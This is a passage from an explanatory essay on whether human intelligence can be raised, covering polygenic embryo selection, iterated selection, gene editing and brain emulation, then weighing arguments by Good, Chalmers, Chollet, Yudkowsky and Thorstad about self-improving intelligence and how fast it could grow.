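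No AI had reportedly done any of this for human intelligence by early October 2026. The nearest success is in medicine. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used software to search published findings for existing drugs that might help people with Covid-19. They suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, and large trials later found that it reduced deaths. As with Don Swanson's suggestion of fish oil for Raynaud's disease, the facts were already in print. But the researchers were looking for a drug to calm a harmful immune reaction and knew of several that acted on the immune system, whereas nobody knows what a drug to raise intelligence should act on.

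The best evidence that missing knowledge is the limit would be an AI that analysed data clearly better than the best neuroscientists but still could not design a treatment from published research. The evidence would be stronger still if the AI identified the measurements it lacked and succeeded once researchers had made them. Current models cannot provide this evidence until they at least match the published methods on problems like those Avanesyan and colleagues set.

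## Whether intelligence can be improved without understanding it

Missing knowledge and limited ability stop people from improving the brain only if they must understand it first. Natural selection and animal breeding both worked without that understanding.

Breeders need animals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and a way to tell which animals are better. They can then predict the result of one round of breeding with a simple rule:

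R = h² × S

Here S is how far the chosen parents are above their generation's average, h² is the share of that advantage their offspring inherit, and R is the gain in the next generation. Suppose a farmer who doesn't know how muscle grows breeds only from chickens that are 500 grams heavier than the flock's average. If h² is 0.4, the chicks should still grow up about 200 grams heavier than the old average.

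Selective breeding can produce enormous gains over many generations. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues reported raising two strains of chicken on the same feed, one that breeders had stopped selecting in 1957 and a commercial one from 2005. At eight weeks the old strain averaged 0.9 kilograms and the modern one 4.2. Modern meat chickens are also more prone to lameness and heart failure, though breeders didn't select for either.

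Brains respond to breeding too. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies, a small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9 percent, and the large-brained females were better at learning to tell two shapes from four. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young.

Selective breeding changes the trait that breeders measure, which may not be the one they want to change. From the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that made few mistakes in a maze and another that made many. By the seventh generation the two lines' error scores barely overlapped. But when Lloyd Searle gave their descendants other tests in 1949, the "maze-bright" rats were not cleverer in general. They seemed keener on food, which was the reward in the maze.

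Breeding people this way would be wrong, and slow, because a human generation takes more than twenty years. Companies now offer a milder form of selection, in which parents use DNA tests to choose among their own embryos.

### How a polygenic score works

The method begins with a genome-wide association study, which needs DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers look at millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs. At each place they count how many copies of a particular variant a person has (0, 1 or 2) and fit a line through the results:

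test score = a + b × copies + adjustments

Here a is the starting level, b is the estimated change in score for each extra copy, and the adjustments allow for age, sex and ancestry. So many comparisons are bound to produce false alarms. With a million independent ones, the usual 5 percent standard would pick out about 50,000 variants that have no effect. Geneticists therefore demand a much stricter standard before they claim that a variant matters:

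0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

A polygenic score adds up the estimates for one person, where each x is the number of copies that person has:

polygenic score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

The sum usually includes many variants that failed the strict standard, because many weak clues can improve a prediction even if some are wrong. Statisticians first shrink the estimates towards zero and adjust for neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit together. The blog post *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, which criticises companies that sell these scores, describes this process as ordinary statistics with very little AI.

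Researchers can calculate a polygenic score without knowing what any of the genetic variants does. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the blogger TsviBT calls this copying nature's work rather than figuring things out ourselves. Billions of living people are natural experiments, and researchers can learn from them which genomes tend to produce able brains without learning how to build one.

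### Why scores need testing on siblings

A genetic variant can predict test results without affecting the brain. It might be more common in a region with good schools or, as Deary and colleagues warned, it might reflect the home the parents provide. People also tend to have children with partners of similar education. Helpful variants then collect in the same families, so the estimated effect of each one includes part of the effects of the others.

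Comparing siblings removes most of these problems. They share their parents and usually their home, and each child randomly inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to do better on tests, a difference in their inherited DNA is probably responsible.

In 2019 Saskia Selzam and colleagues studied fraternal twins and found that, for educational and cognitive traits, the effects of polygenic scores looked about 60 percent larger between families than within them. Most of the gap disappeared when they accounted for the families' socioeconomic status. A couple's embryos are siblings too, so only the smaller effect within families is useful for choosing among them.

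### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and lets the embryos grow for about five days. To score them, an embryologist takes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which later becomes the placenta, and freezes the embryos while a laboratory reads the DNA. The parents see the scores and decide which embryo to use, and no one alters the DNA.

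The expected gain over an average embryo depends on three quantities:

expected gain = E(n) × σ × √r²

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The standard deviation of true ability between siblings is σ. If siblings' abilities correlate at 0.5, half of the usual variance of 15² remains between them, so:

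σ = √(225 × 0.5) ≈ 10.6

Finally, r² is the share of the differences between siblings that the score accounts for. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that sells embryo scores, puts its own figure at about 19 percent. With ten embryos, that gives:

1.54 × 10.6 × √0.19 ≈ 7.1 IQ points

The table shows how the gain changes with the number of embryos. The last column shows what the gain would be if geneticists knew the effect of every variant, assuming that genes account for half of the differences in intelligence and that half of those genetic differences lie between siblings.

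| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if the score explains 19% | Gain with perfect knowledge of genes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 11.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 points | 14.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.6 points | 18.8 points |

Selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds fewer than five IQ points at the accuracy of today's polygenic scores, and few couples could produce a hundred. More accurate scores also help only moderately. The gain is proportional to the square root of the share of variance in intelligence that a score explains (r²), so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance.

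### From three points to seven

In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated much smaller gains than Nucleus claims. A news article that Freedom Bunker reposted gives their estimates as about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. By the formula above, those gains correspond to a score that accounts for only about 4 percent of the differences between siblings. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern calculated a similar gain of about three points from the best score available in 2016, and a maximum of about nine points from common variants when choosing from ten embryos.

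Nucleus announced its new model in September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's technical paper describes a score built from about seven million genetic variants and tested on about 40,000 siblings. The company expects an average difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and 10.8 points with five.

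The founder, Kian Sadeghi, advertised the larger figure as 14 points of optimisation. But parents who ignored the scores would get an average embryo, not the worst one, and the company itself estimates the gain over an average embryo at 7.2 points. That nearly matches the 7.1 calculated above, which confirms the company's arithmetic but not the 19 percent it starts from.

The 19 percent looks high beside the estimate by van den Berg and colleagues that all common variants together account for only 16 percent of the differences in test scores. Most of the gap may come from a correction. According to the article on Freedom Bunker, Nucleus adjusted its figure for the unreliability of the test, which is the UK Biobank's short quiz of verbal and numerical reasoning. People who take such a quiz twice often get different results, and no DNA score can predict that kind of error. If about 60 percent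 of the variation in results reflects lasting differences between people, the uncorrected figure would be:

0.19 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11

That is near the top of the range other researchers have reported. The correction is legitimate, since parents care about ability rather than luck on the test, but it does not make a two-minute test a measure of g. If the ability the test measures correlated at 0.8 with g, the expected gain in g would be 5.7 points rather than 7.1.

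A rival company, Herasight, claimed a gain of six to nine points in 2025, according to the blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Herasight has also accused Nucleus of misleading predictions. It is mildly reassuring that the two rivals reached similar figures, but both profit from high ones. Gains of around five points with ten embryos seem plausible for families like those in the data, and independent researchers could check this by scoring other groups of adult siblings.

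### What the average hides

A couple can't infer much about one child from an average gain of seven points, because the score leaves about four-fifths of the differences between siblings unexplained. The chance that the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow into the more intelligent adult is:

½ + arcsin(√0.19) / π ≈ 0.64

Even the top-scoring of ten embryos would turn out below the family's average about one time in four. Karavani's team found that scores were also unreliable for height, which is easier to predict. In 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven.

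This was the main problem for the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog. On 11 September 2026 it recommended that Nucleus change or withdraw several claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the division found the advertisements overstated the test's accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), the division reasoned that an average benefit in very large groups does not show that a test can reliably rank the four or five embryos a couple has. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

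The watchdog was right about the advertising, because a company that picks the abler of two embryos 64 percent of the time cannot claim to know which will be the smartest. But whether people can raise intelligence at all depends on the average, and selection can raise the average across many couples even if the result for each couple is uncertain. The ruling also came a week before Sadeghi announced the new model, so it may not have covered the evidence for the 19 percent.

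Doctors have been just as critical. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine announced that scoring embryos for common diseases was unproven and that clinics should not offer it outside supervised research (ASRM, 2025). The full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), places scores for intelligence outside reproductive medicine. So the society has refused to endorse choosing embryos by IQ, but it has not examined whether doing so works.

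### Other weaknesses of embryo selection

ASRM points out that IVF often yields too few embryos for a ranking to matter, and some patients have only one. The top-ranked embryo may also fail to become a baby. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success and the parents tried the embryos in order of rank, the average gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.1 points to about 5.2.

Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly of European ancestry. Many variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit with the variant that has the effect, and those pairings differ between populations. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues found that, across 17 traits, scores built from European data accounted for about four and a half times less of the variation among people of African ancestry than among Europeans.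 If that held for intelligence, the seven-point gain would shrink to just over three.

A genetic variant that raises test scores may have other effects. Research mentioned by MeteoWeb links selection for success at school with a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Parents could also score embryos for such illnesses and accept a smaller gain in intelligence, but only for illnesses that geneticists can predict. The danger is limited, however, because selection picks among children the parents could have had by chance, whereas a drug or an edited gene might have an entirely new effect.

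Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P why using polygenic risk scores to select embryos is bad science* correctly adds that genetic variation within one family is limited, but siblings are less alike than this suggests. IQ has a standard deviation of 10.6 points within a family, so two siblings differ by 12 points on average, compared with 17 for two strangers. The article's stronger objection is that variants linked to a disadvantage in adults might have important functions in the embryo. Studies of grown siblings cannot detect this, because they include only embryos that survived.

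Finally, no child whose parents used one of the new scores to choose an embryo for intelligence has grown up. Nucleus began selling embryo scores in June 2025, so the first results in adults are about twenty years away. Studies of siblings are a better substitute than they may seem, because chance distributes genes among embryos just as it did among those siblings. But the siblings in the UK Biobank were born decades ago, and variants that helped people in the schools of the 1950s may matter less in the schools of the 2030s.

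### Selecting more than once

The gain from choosing once is small because a couple's embryos contain only the variation that two parents provide. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if scientists could select repeatedly in the laboratory:

1. They score a batch of embryos and pick the best.
2. They grow stem cells from it, which can turn into any type of cell.
3. They turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm.
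4. They combine these with eggs and sperm from other chosen embryos to make a new batch, and start again.

Each round of selection might take months instead of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing one of ten embryos once would add 11.5 IQ points, assuming accurate knowledge of the genetic variants' effects. They put the upper limit at about 65 points for five rounds and about 130 for ten.

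TsviBT makes a similar calculation with a real polygenic score that accounts for at least 12 percent of the differences between people. If scientists could produce a genome whose score was ten standard deviations above average, only about a third of that advantage would carry over into intelligence, because √0.12 is about 0.35. Rounding down, TsviBT gets:

10 × ⅓ × 15 = 50 IQ points

This probably overstates what the score could do, since the 12 percent includes some of the misleading effects that sibling studies remove. The result would still far exceed what parents can get by choosing once.

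But nobody can yet do it safely. TsviBT thinks the main bottleneck is a cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and a baby needs both kinds to develop normally. Cells that have spent months in a dish may have lost them or acquired the wrong ones. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues have bred healthy mice from eggs they made out of stem cells, so the problem can probably be solved. Researchers wouldn't need to understand how people think to solve it, though they would need to know more about how eggs and sperm develop.

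### Editing genes

Scientists could edit the variants into an embryo's DNA instead of waiting for a good combination to turn up. CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. Newer tools can change a single letter without cutting both strands.

Editing requires more knowledge than selection. Someone who selects a whole embryo gets each marker along with its neighbouring variants, including whichever one has the effect. An editor has to know which variant that is, because changing only the marker would achieve nothing. Researchers have identified only 13 likely causal variants with high confidence.

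Suppose that each of those 13 accounts for 0.01 percent of the differences between people and that half of all copies are the better version. Each better copy would then add b points, where:

b = √(0.0001 × 225 / 0.5) ≈ 0.2

An average embryo already has the better version of each variant in one of its two copies, so correcting all 13 would add fewer than three points, less than a couple could expect from choosing among ten embryos. An editor who wanted to add thirty points would need about 140 variants known to affect intelligence, and would have to change them all without damaging anything else. Even then, nobody would need to know how any of the variants affects the brain.

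In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of babies to try to make them resistant to HIV. He spent three years in prison. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, one of at least two American companies now working on edited embryos. Its scientists test editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with serious inherited diseases. The company aims to prevent those diseases, but its work is at an early stage. American law forbids making a baby from an edited embryo.

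TsviBT also considers editing the brain cells of adults. Scientists would have to deliver the editing tool to billions of neurons, and it would miss many of them. By adulthood, many of the relevant genes have already had their effect, and the periods in which children learn most easily are over. TsviBT guesses that a gain of two or three standard deviations is an optimistic ceiling. That would still be 30 to 45 IQ points, but nobody has tried the treatment.

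### Copying brains

The most literal way to copy an able mind would be brain emulation, in which scientists scan someone's brain in great detail and simulate it on a computer. If the simulation behaved like the original, they could run it faster or make a thousand copies. In principle they would only need to know how neurons behave, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read.

The worm research described earlier shows that a wiring diagram is not enough to predict how neurons will respond. TsviBT suspects that the worst gap in knowledge concerns slow changes. Researchers know something about what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but very little about processes that take more than five seconds, which include much of learning. A partly accurate copy of a brain might also have different values from the original person without the copy or its makers noticing.

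A faithful copy of a brain, run at ten times the speed, would have only ideas that the original could eventually have had. To make it more intelligent, researchers would have to change it. TsviBT therefore counts emulation as a case of figuring things out ourselves. A cruder option is to make small random changes to many copies, test them and keep the best, as a breeder does. Researchers would then be experimenting on minds that might suffer and could not leave the laboratory.

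Connecting brain tissue directly is another form of copying, because it relies on neurons' ability to organise themselves. TsviBT imagines adding electronic links between distant regions of one brain, or between two people's brains. TsviBT says that present implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a large effect on problem-solving within one brain would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

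The four main methods need different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What people must know | What they can do without knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | Which genomes go with higher scores | Which variants have the effect |
| Selecting repeatedly in the laboratory | The same, and how to make healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells | Which variants have the effect |
| Editing embryos | Exactly which variants have the effect | How the variants change the brain |
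| Emulating a brain | How each type of neuron behaves, quickly and slowly | How the whole brain reasons |

### Going beyond the most intelligent people

Copying genetic variants is safest when healthy people already have similar combinations. If scientists gave a child a combination of common variants like those found in healthy people with IQs of 145, they would have good reason to expect a similar result.

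TsviBT wants to go much further, to seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level, so probably no one alive has. IQ tests could not identify such a person, because their publishers have too few people at that level to set a standard.

Breeding experiments suggest that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. In 1896 researchers in Illinois began breeding maize for higher oil content in the kernels, which was then about 5 percent. After a century of selection it was around 20 percent, far more than any of the original plants had. Chickens in 2005 were several times heavier than those of 1957. In both cases many small genetic effects added up.

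But the breeders grew and measured every generation, so when a line of chickens went lame, they could see it and choose different parents. Scientists who ran ten rounds of selection in a dish would never see an adult from the first nine. The genetic score they selected on would also become less accurate with each round, because the markers it uses gradually separate from the nearby variants that affect intelligence. Variants that help separately might do harm in combinations no human has ever had. And if the score partly rewarded some trait other than intelligence, as Tryon's maze did, ten rounds of selection would greatly increase that trait.

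Understanding the mechanism would let scientists predict some of these problems. The alternative is to take a small step, wait twenty years to see how the children turn out, and then take another. So scientists could probably achieve the first thirty points or so without understanding the brain, provided they could make healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells. To go beyond the range of living people, they would have to either understand it or wait a very long time, and the children would suffer from any mistake.

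### Time, money, law and consent

A fourth possible answer is therefore that people already have enough knowledge and ability, and the brain has enough room to improve, but improving intelligence takes decades, costs a lot, breaks the law or requires deciding for someone who cannot consent.

The claim that intelligence can be improved without understanding it is largely correct for a gain of a few points in the next generation. A couple with ten embryos can choose the one with the highest genetic score without anyone learning anything new about the brain. Selection is not quite deliberate improvement, because it doesn't change anyone who already exists, but it would raise the average of a generation. On the assumptions used here, a child chosen from ten embryos would be about three times as likely as other children to have an IQ of 145 or more.

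The effect on a country's average would be tiny for now. About 2.6 percent of American babies born in 2023 came from IVF. If each had gained five points, the national average for that year's babies would have risen by about 0.13 points. Cost is one reason the share is so low. A patient quoted in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* said she had paid Nucleus about $10,000, on top of the cost of fertility treatment. ASRM notes that insurance does not cover embryo scores, so richer families would benefit first.

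The law varies by country and method. American parents may choose embryos by their predicted IQ, although the doctors disapprove. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. Editing embryos faces much stronger opposition, as He Jiankui's imprisonment shows.

Consent is a harder problem than money because embryos can't give it. Parents make many other choices for their children, such as where they grow up and which school they attend, and TsviBT argues that scientists could also choose genes for health and sanity. Selection raises less of a consent problem than editing, because a child who regretted being the highest-scoring embryo would not otherwise have existed, while an editing mistake could harm a child who would have been healthy.

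Changing the law would do little for an adult who wants to be more intelligent, because there is no effective treatment to legalise. The fourth answer also fits repeated selection less well than it fits a single choice, because scientists still don't know how to give laboratory-made eggs and sperm the right epigenetic marks. More money might help them find out.

Some of the legal obstacles exist because knowledge is missing. ASRM opposes disease scores partly because nobody has shown that they are safe and accurate in practice, and fear of accidental damage is one reason governments forbid creating edited babies. Experiments on animals and cells could reduce these doubts. To remove them, researchers would eventually have to follow children from birth to adulthood, which for editing would require creating edited children first.

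## What follows for intelligence that improves itself

If a first generation of more intelligent people grew up, some of them might become scientists and find better ways to raise intelligence, and their children might do better still. This process, in which each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next, is called bootstrapping.

The mathematician I. J. Good described bootstrapping in machines in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

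The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into three claims:

1. People will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be a machine more intelligent than any person.
3. That machine will lead to others as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

The second claim depends on people building the first machine by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent results. He notes that having children is not obviously extendible, because getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change that. Writing or training a program probably is extendible, since programmers can improve almost any program.

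The third claim depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that this could fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 percent.

Chalmers thinks bootstrapping could begin with people, because someone with an enhanced brain might discover further enhancements that nobody today could find. But he expects this to be at best a first stage, since neurons are slow and the brain's organisation may limit how far anyone can improve it.

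### What human failure proves

People have not bootstrapped their own brains, which suggests an argument against Good:

1. Human beings are intelligent.
2. Human beings have not bootstrapped their own brains.
3. Therefore intelligence is not enough for bootstrapping.

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, made a similar argument in 2017. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as observing that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

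Chollet's argument shows only that human-level intelligence has not been enough so far, with the knowledge and time people have had. In 1900 someone could have made the same argument about aeroplanes, since billions of people had lived and died without flying one. The billions of people in Chollet's argument were not all trying to design a better brain, and most of them lived before anyone had heard of a neuron or a gene. Chollet is also talking about a single brain working alone, and no one could build a mobile phone that way either.

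What the human record suggests about machines depends on why people have failed:

| Why people have not bootstrapped | What this suggests about a machine that tries to improve itself |
|---|---|
| They lack knowledge of the brain | It will need facts too, but about its own workings, which may be easier to study |
| They are not able enough | A machine with more ability might succeed |
| The evolved brain leaves little room for improvement | Very little, because the machine did not evolve |
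| They have lacked the time, money or permission | Very little, because people have hardly tried |

The argument is strongest if missing knowledge is the obstacle, because a very clever machine might then have to wait for experiments just as people do. If limited ability is the obstacle, the argument supports the opposite conclusion, because more intelligence is what people have lacked.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same human record. He argues that civilisation advanced even though nobody could use its discoveries to improve the brain, so a machine that could improve its own workings should advance much faster. He is right only if machines are easier to improve than brains.

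### If each generation improved the next

A simple model shows how bootstrapping might work in people. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose the first generation gains 7 IQ points, roughly the claimed gain from choosing among ten embryos, and each later gain is r times the one before. After n generations the total is:

total gain = 7 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If a generation takes 25 years, the results are:

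| r | After 1 generation | After 5 generations (125 years) | After 10 generations (250 years) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 7 points | 13.6 points | 14.0 points |
| 1 | 7 points | 35 points | 70 points |
| 1.1 | 7 points | 43 points | 112 points |

With r at 0.5, the total approaches a limit of 14 points. With r at 1, it grows by the same amount every generation. With r at 1.1, each generation's gain is larger than the last, but the first 43 points would still take 125 years. No IQ test could measure a gain of 112 points, so that figure means little except that the model has gone far beyond anything known.

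Yudkowsky asks much the same question about machines. He calls it the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power a mind gains by using what it already has to improve itself. If the returns are too low, the process dies out, as it does in the model when r is below 1.

Bootstrapping would begin only if more intelligent people made later gains larger than they would otherwise have been. A steady gain in every generation would not prove that this was happening. Breeders made chickens heavier for half a century, though the heavier chickens did nothing to improve the breeding. Parents could likewise keep raising intelligence by choosing embryos until useful genetic variants ran short.

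Missing knowledge would tend to keep r down, because learning about people is slow. Cleverer scientists would waste fewer experiments, but children would take just as long to grow up. Better genetic data would help for a while. But under the formula given earlier for embryo selection, keeping r at 1.1 would require the share of sibling differences that the score explains to grow by about a fifth in each generation, from 19 percent at the start to 41 percent in the fifth. By the seventh generation the model requires a gain of 12.4 points, but parents with ten embryos would gain only about 11.5 even with perfect knowledge of genes.

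If limited ability is the obstacle, r could be high, because each gain would remove part of the obstacle. But if people are not able enough to make the first gain, the process would not start, whatever the value of r. Embryo selection could provide that first gain because it requires little understanding.

Even then, a 7-point gain might not be enough to keep the process going. If every child had it, people with an IQ of 145 or more would be about three times as common, and brilliant researchers might be too. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy halved about every 13 years. At that rate, it falls to just over a quarter of its starting level in 25 years. If productivity in intelligence research fell as fast, three times as many brilliant researchers would not quite make up for the decline.

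If the evolved brain leaves little room to improve, r should fall below 1. Scientists would probably make the easiest improvements first, and they can repair each harmful mutation only once. Later changes would be more likely to disrupt some other part of the brain.

### Brains, tools and civilisation

Chollet thinks self-improvement happens to civilisation and not to brains. People use books, mathematics and computers to make better books, mathematics and computers. The writer Ted Chiang takes a similar view. In a passage that Choe Lab (2021) quotes, he gives double-entry bookkeeping as an example of a tool that makes people better at thinking without making them more intelligent.

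Chollet expects AI to contribute to this process without greatly speeding it up, because the slower parts will soon hold back any part that improves quickly. He points out that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as it did between 1950 and 2000.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, responds to Chollet's essay almost line by line. He broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently, but he blames bureaucracy. He argues that one mind can outdo a civilisation. People had spent centuries learning to play Go well, yet the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after playing against itself for three days. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players, so adding more brains can be a very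 inefficient way to add intelligence.

These are good counterexamples, but both come from games, where the players already know all the rules. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. The examples show that a single mind can beat a large community when the task requires only thinking. They are much weaker evidence about brain research, which also requires experiments.

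Chollet also claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be about 50 times as fast. By the earlier formula for the effect of faster thinking, thinking would have to take up 98 percent of the time in AI research for this to be true. Yudkowsky answers that such researchers would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. They probably would, but nobody knows how much of the waiting they could avoid.

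Hall's view lies between these two. He suggests that a machine with an IQ of 100, however fast it ran, might just get a lot of work done. He thinks unlimited self-improvement would require a community of machines as able as research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than many people feared.

Parts of Hall's 2007 argument now look weak. Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well. A company with one machine researcher could also make thousands of copies and have a large community at once. However, identical copies might all make the same mistakes, and Hall values a scientific community largely because its members have different expectations and can correct one another.

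### What software can do that a brain cannot

For decades, AI researchers wrote programs that were supposed to keep improving themselves, but all of them stopped at a disappointingly low level. Hall thinks AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, came closest. Sceptics called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". So being software is not enough for bootstrapping, but it does remove several obstacles that people face.

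A program with access to its own files can read every number in them, while people cannot measure the strengths of the connections in their own brains. But reading the numbers is not enough to understand how the program works. Researchers can read all of a language model's weights and still cannot explain most of what the model does.

Developers can also copy a program, change the copy and compare it with the original. If the change does harm, they can delete the copy, but a surgeon has no backup from which to restore a patient. Developers can also transfer anything useful that one copy learns to all the others, whereas a newborn child, as Yudkowsky points out, has to learn from the beginning.

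Developers can also test changes faster. They can often see within hours or weeks whether a change has made a program more capable, while a treatment given to infants takes about twenty years to assess. Fast tests make missing knowledge less of a limit because they supply the missing facts quickly. They also let developers try many ideas they do not fully understand.

The limits that come from human evolution mostly do not apply to computers. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, but a computer has no such limit, and its owners can buy more memory. The parts of a trained network do depend on one another, so changing one may damage the rest, as it may in a brain. If that happens, the developers can go back to the original network.

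Software does not remove the ability limit so easily, because someone still has to think of improvements. But developers already make AI more capable in a way that resembles breeding. They train larger networks on more data and keep the versions that do best on tests, without knowing in detail what those networks have learned. The best reason not to apply the argument from human failure to machines is that people, who have hardly raised their own intelligence, have made machines far more capable within a few decades while understanding little of how those machines think.

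### Why the gains might shrink

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow very fast for very long. An intelligence explosion, as he uses the term, would make machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an extreme claim needs unusually strong evidence.

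Part of Thorstad's case is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He admits that an AI could cope better than people with the growing amount that researchers have to learn, but it would still be left with the ideas that are harder to find.

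A single slow step can also hold back everything else, as slow experiments do in brain research. AI depends on factories, power stations and mines, which take time to build. Physical laws limit how small the parts of a computer chip can get.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown far more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, yet it sounds absurd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power brought only a steady rise in players' ratings.

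That last comparison depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, notes that chess ratings are a logarithm of playing strength. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. IQ scores are even less suitable for measuring proportionate growth because they have no true zero, so nobody can use them to test the proportionality thesis in people.

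Chalmers supports that thesis with the example of Alan Turing. Chalmers thinks Turing was only a fairly small amount better at designing machines than an average person, but that this was enough for him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that plenty of people in Turing's day were cleverer than Turing but far worse at designing such machines. If so, a general rise in intelligence might improve the skill of raising intelligence less than Chalmers expects.

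Thorstad's objections give good reason to doubt that intelligence will grow a thousandfold, but less reason to doubt that it could improve over a few rounds. He accepts that falling productivity may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Raising an average person to the level of the most able people alive might take only a few rounds.

### How long each cycle takes

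Even if each gain is larger than the last, growth can be slow. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. That gave the team time to shut the reactor down safely.

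The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach an average of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows how much the length of a cycle can affect the speed of growth, though Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that researchers have neglected this. Many economic models treat self-improvement as continuous, and in some of them capability reaches infinity by a particular date. The infinity stands for extremely fast growth, and hardly anyone takes it literally. If improvement instead comes in separate steps that each take a fixed amount of time, capability cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gain from each step, because only a finite number of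 steps fit into the time available.

It could do so if each step were sufficiently shorter than the last. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so they need only one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

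According to the Forethought paper, the steps are very unlikely to keep shrinking like this. An AI can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. Once the steps could get no shorter, growth might become a fast exponential and later level off. That could still be dangerous, because if AI made research just ten times as fast, society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

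The cycle can hardly get shorter in people. Repeated selection in a laboratory might produce ten generations of embryos in a few years, but the added intelligence helps with further improvement only once someone has grown up, learned the science and improved on it, which takes about 25 years. A machine that took six months over each step could complete the five steps of the earlier model in two and a half years, compared with 125 years for people. A treatment that made adults more intelligent would greatly shorten the human cycle, but none exists.

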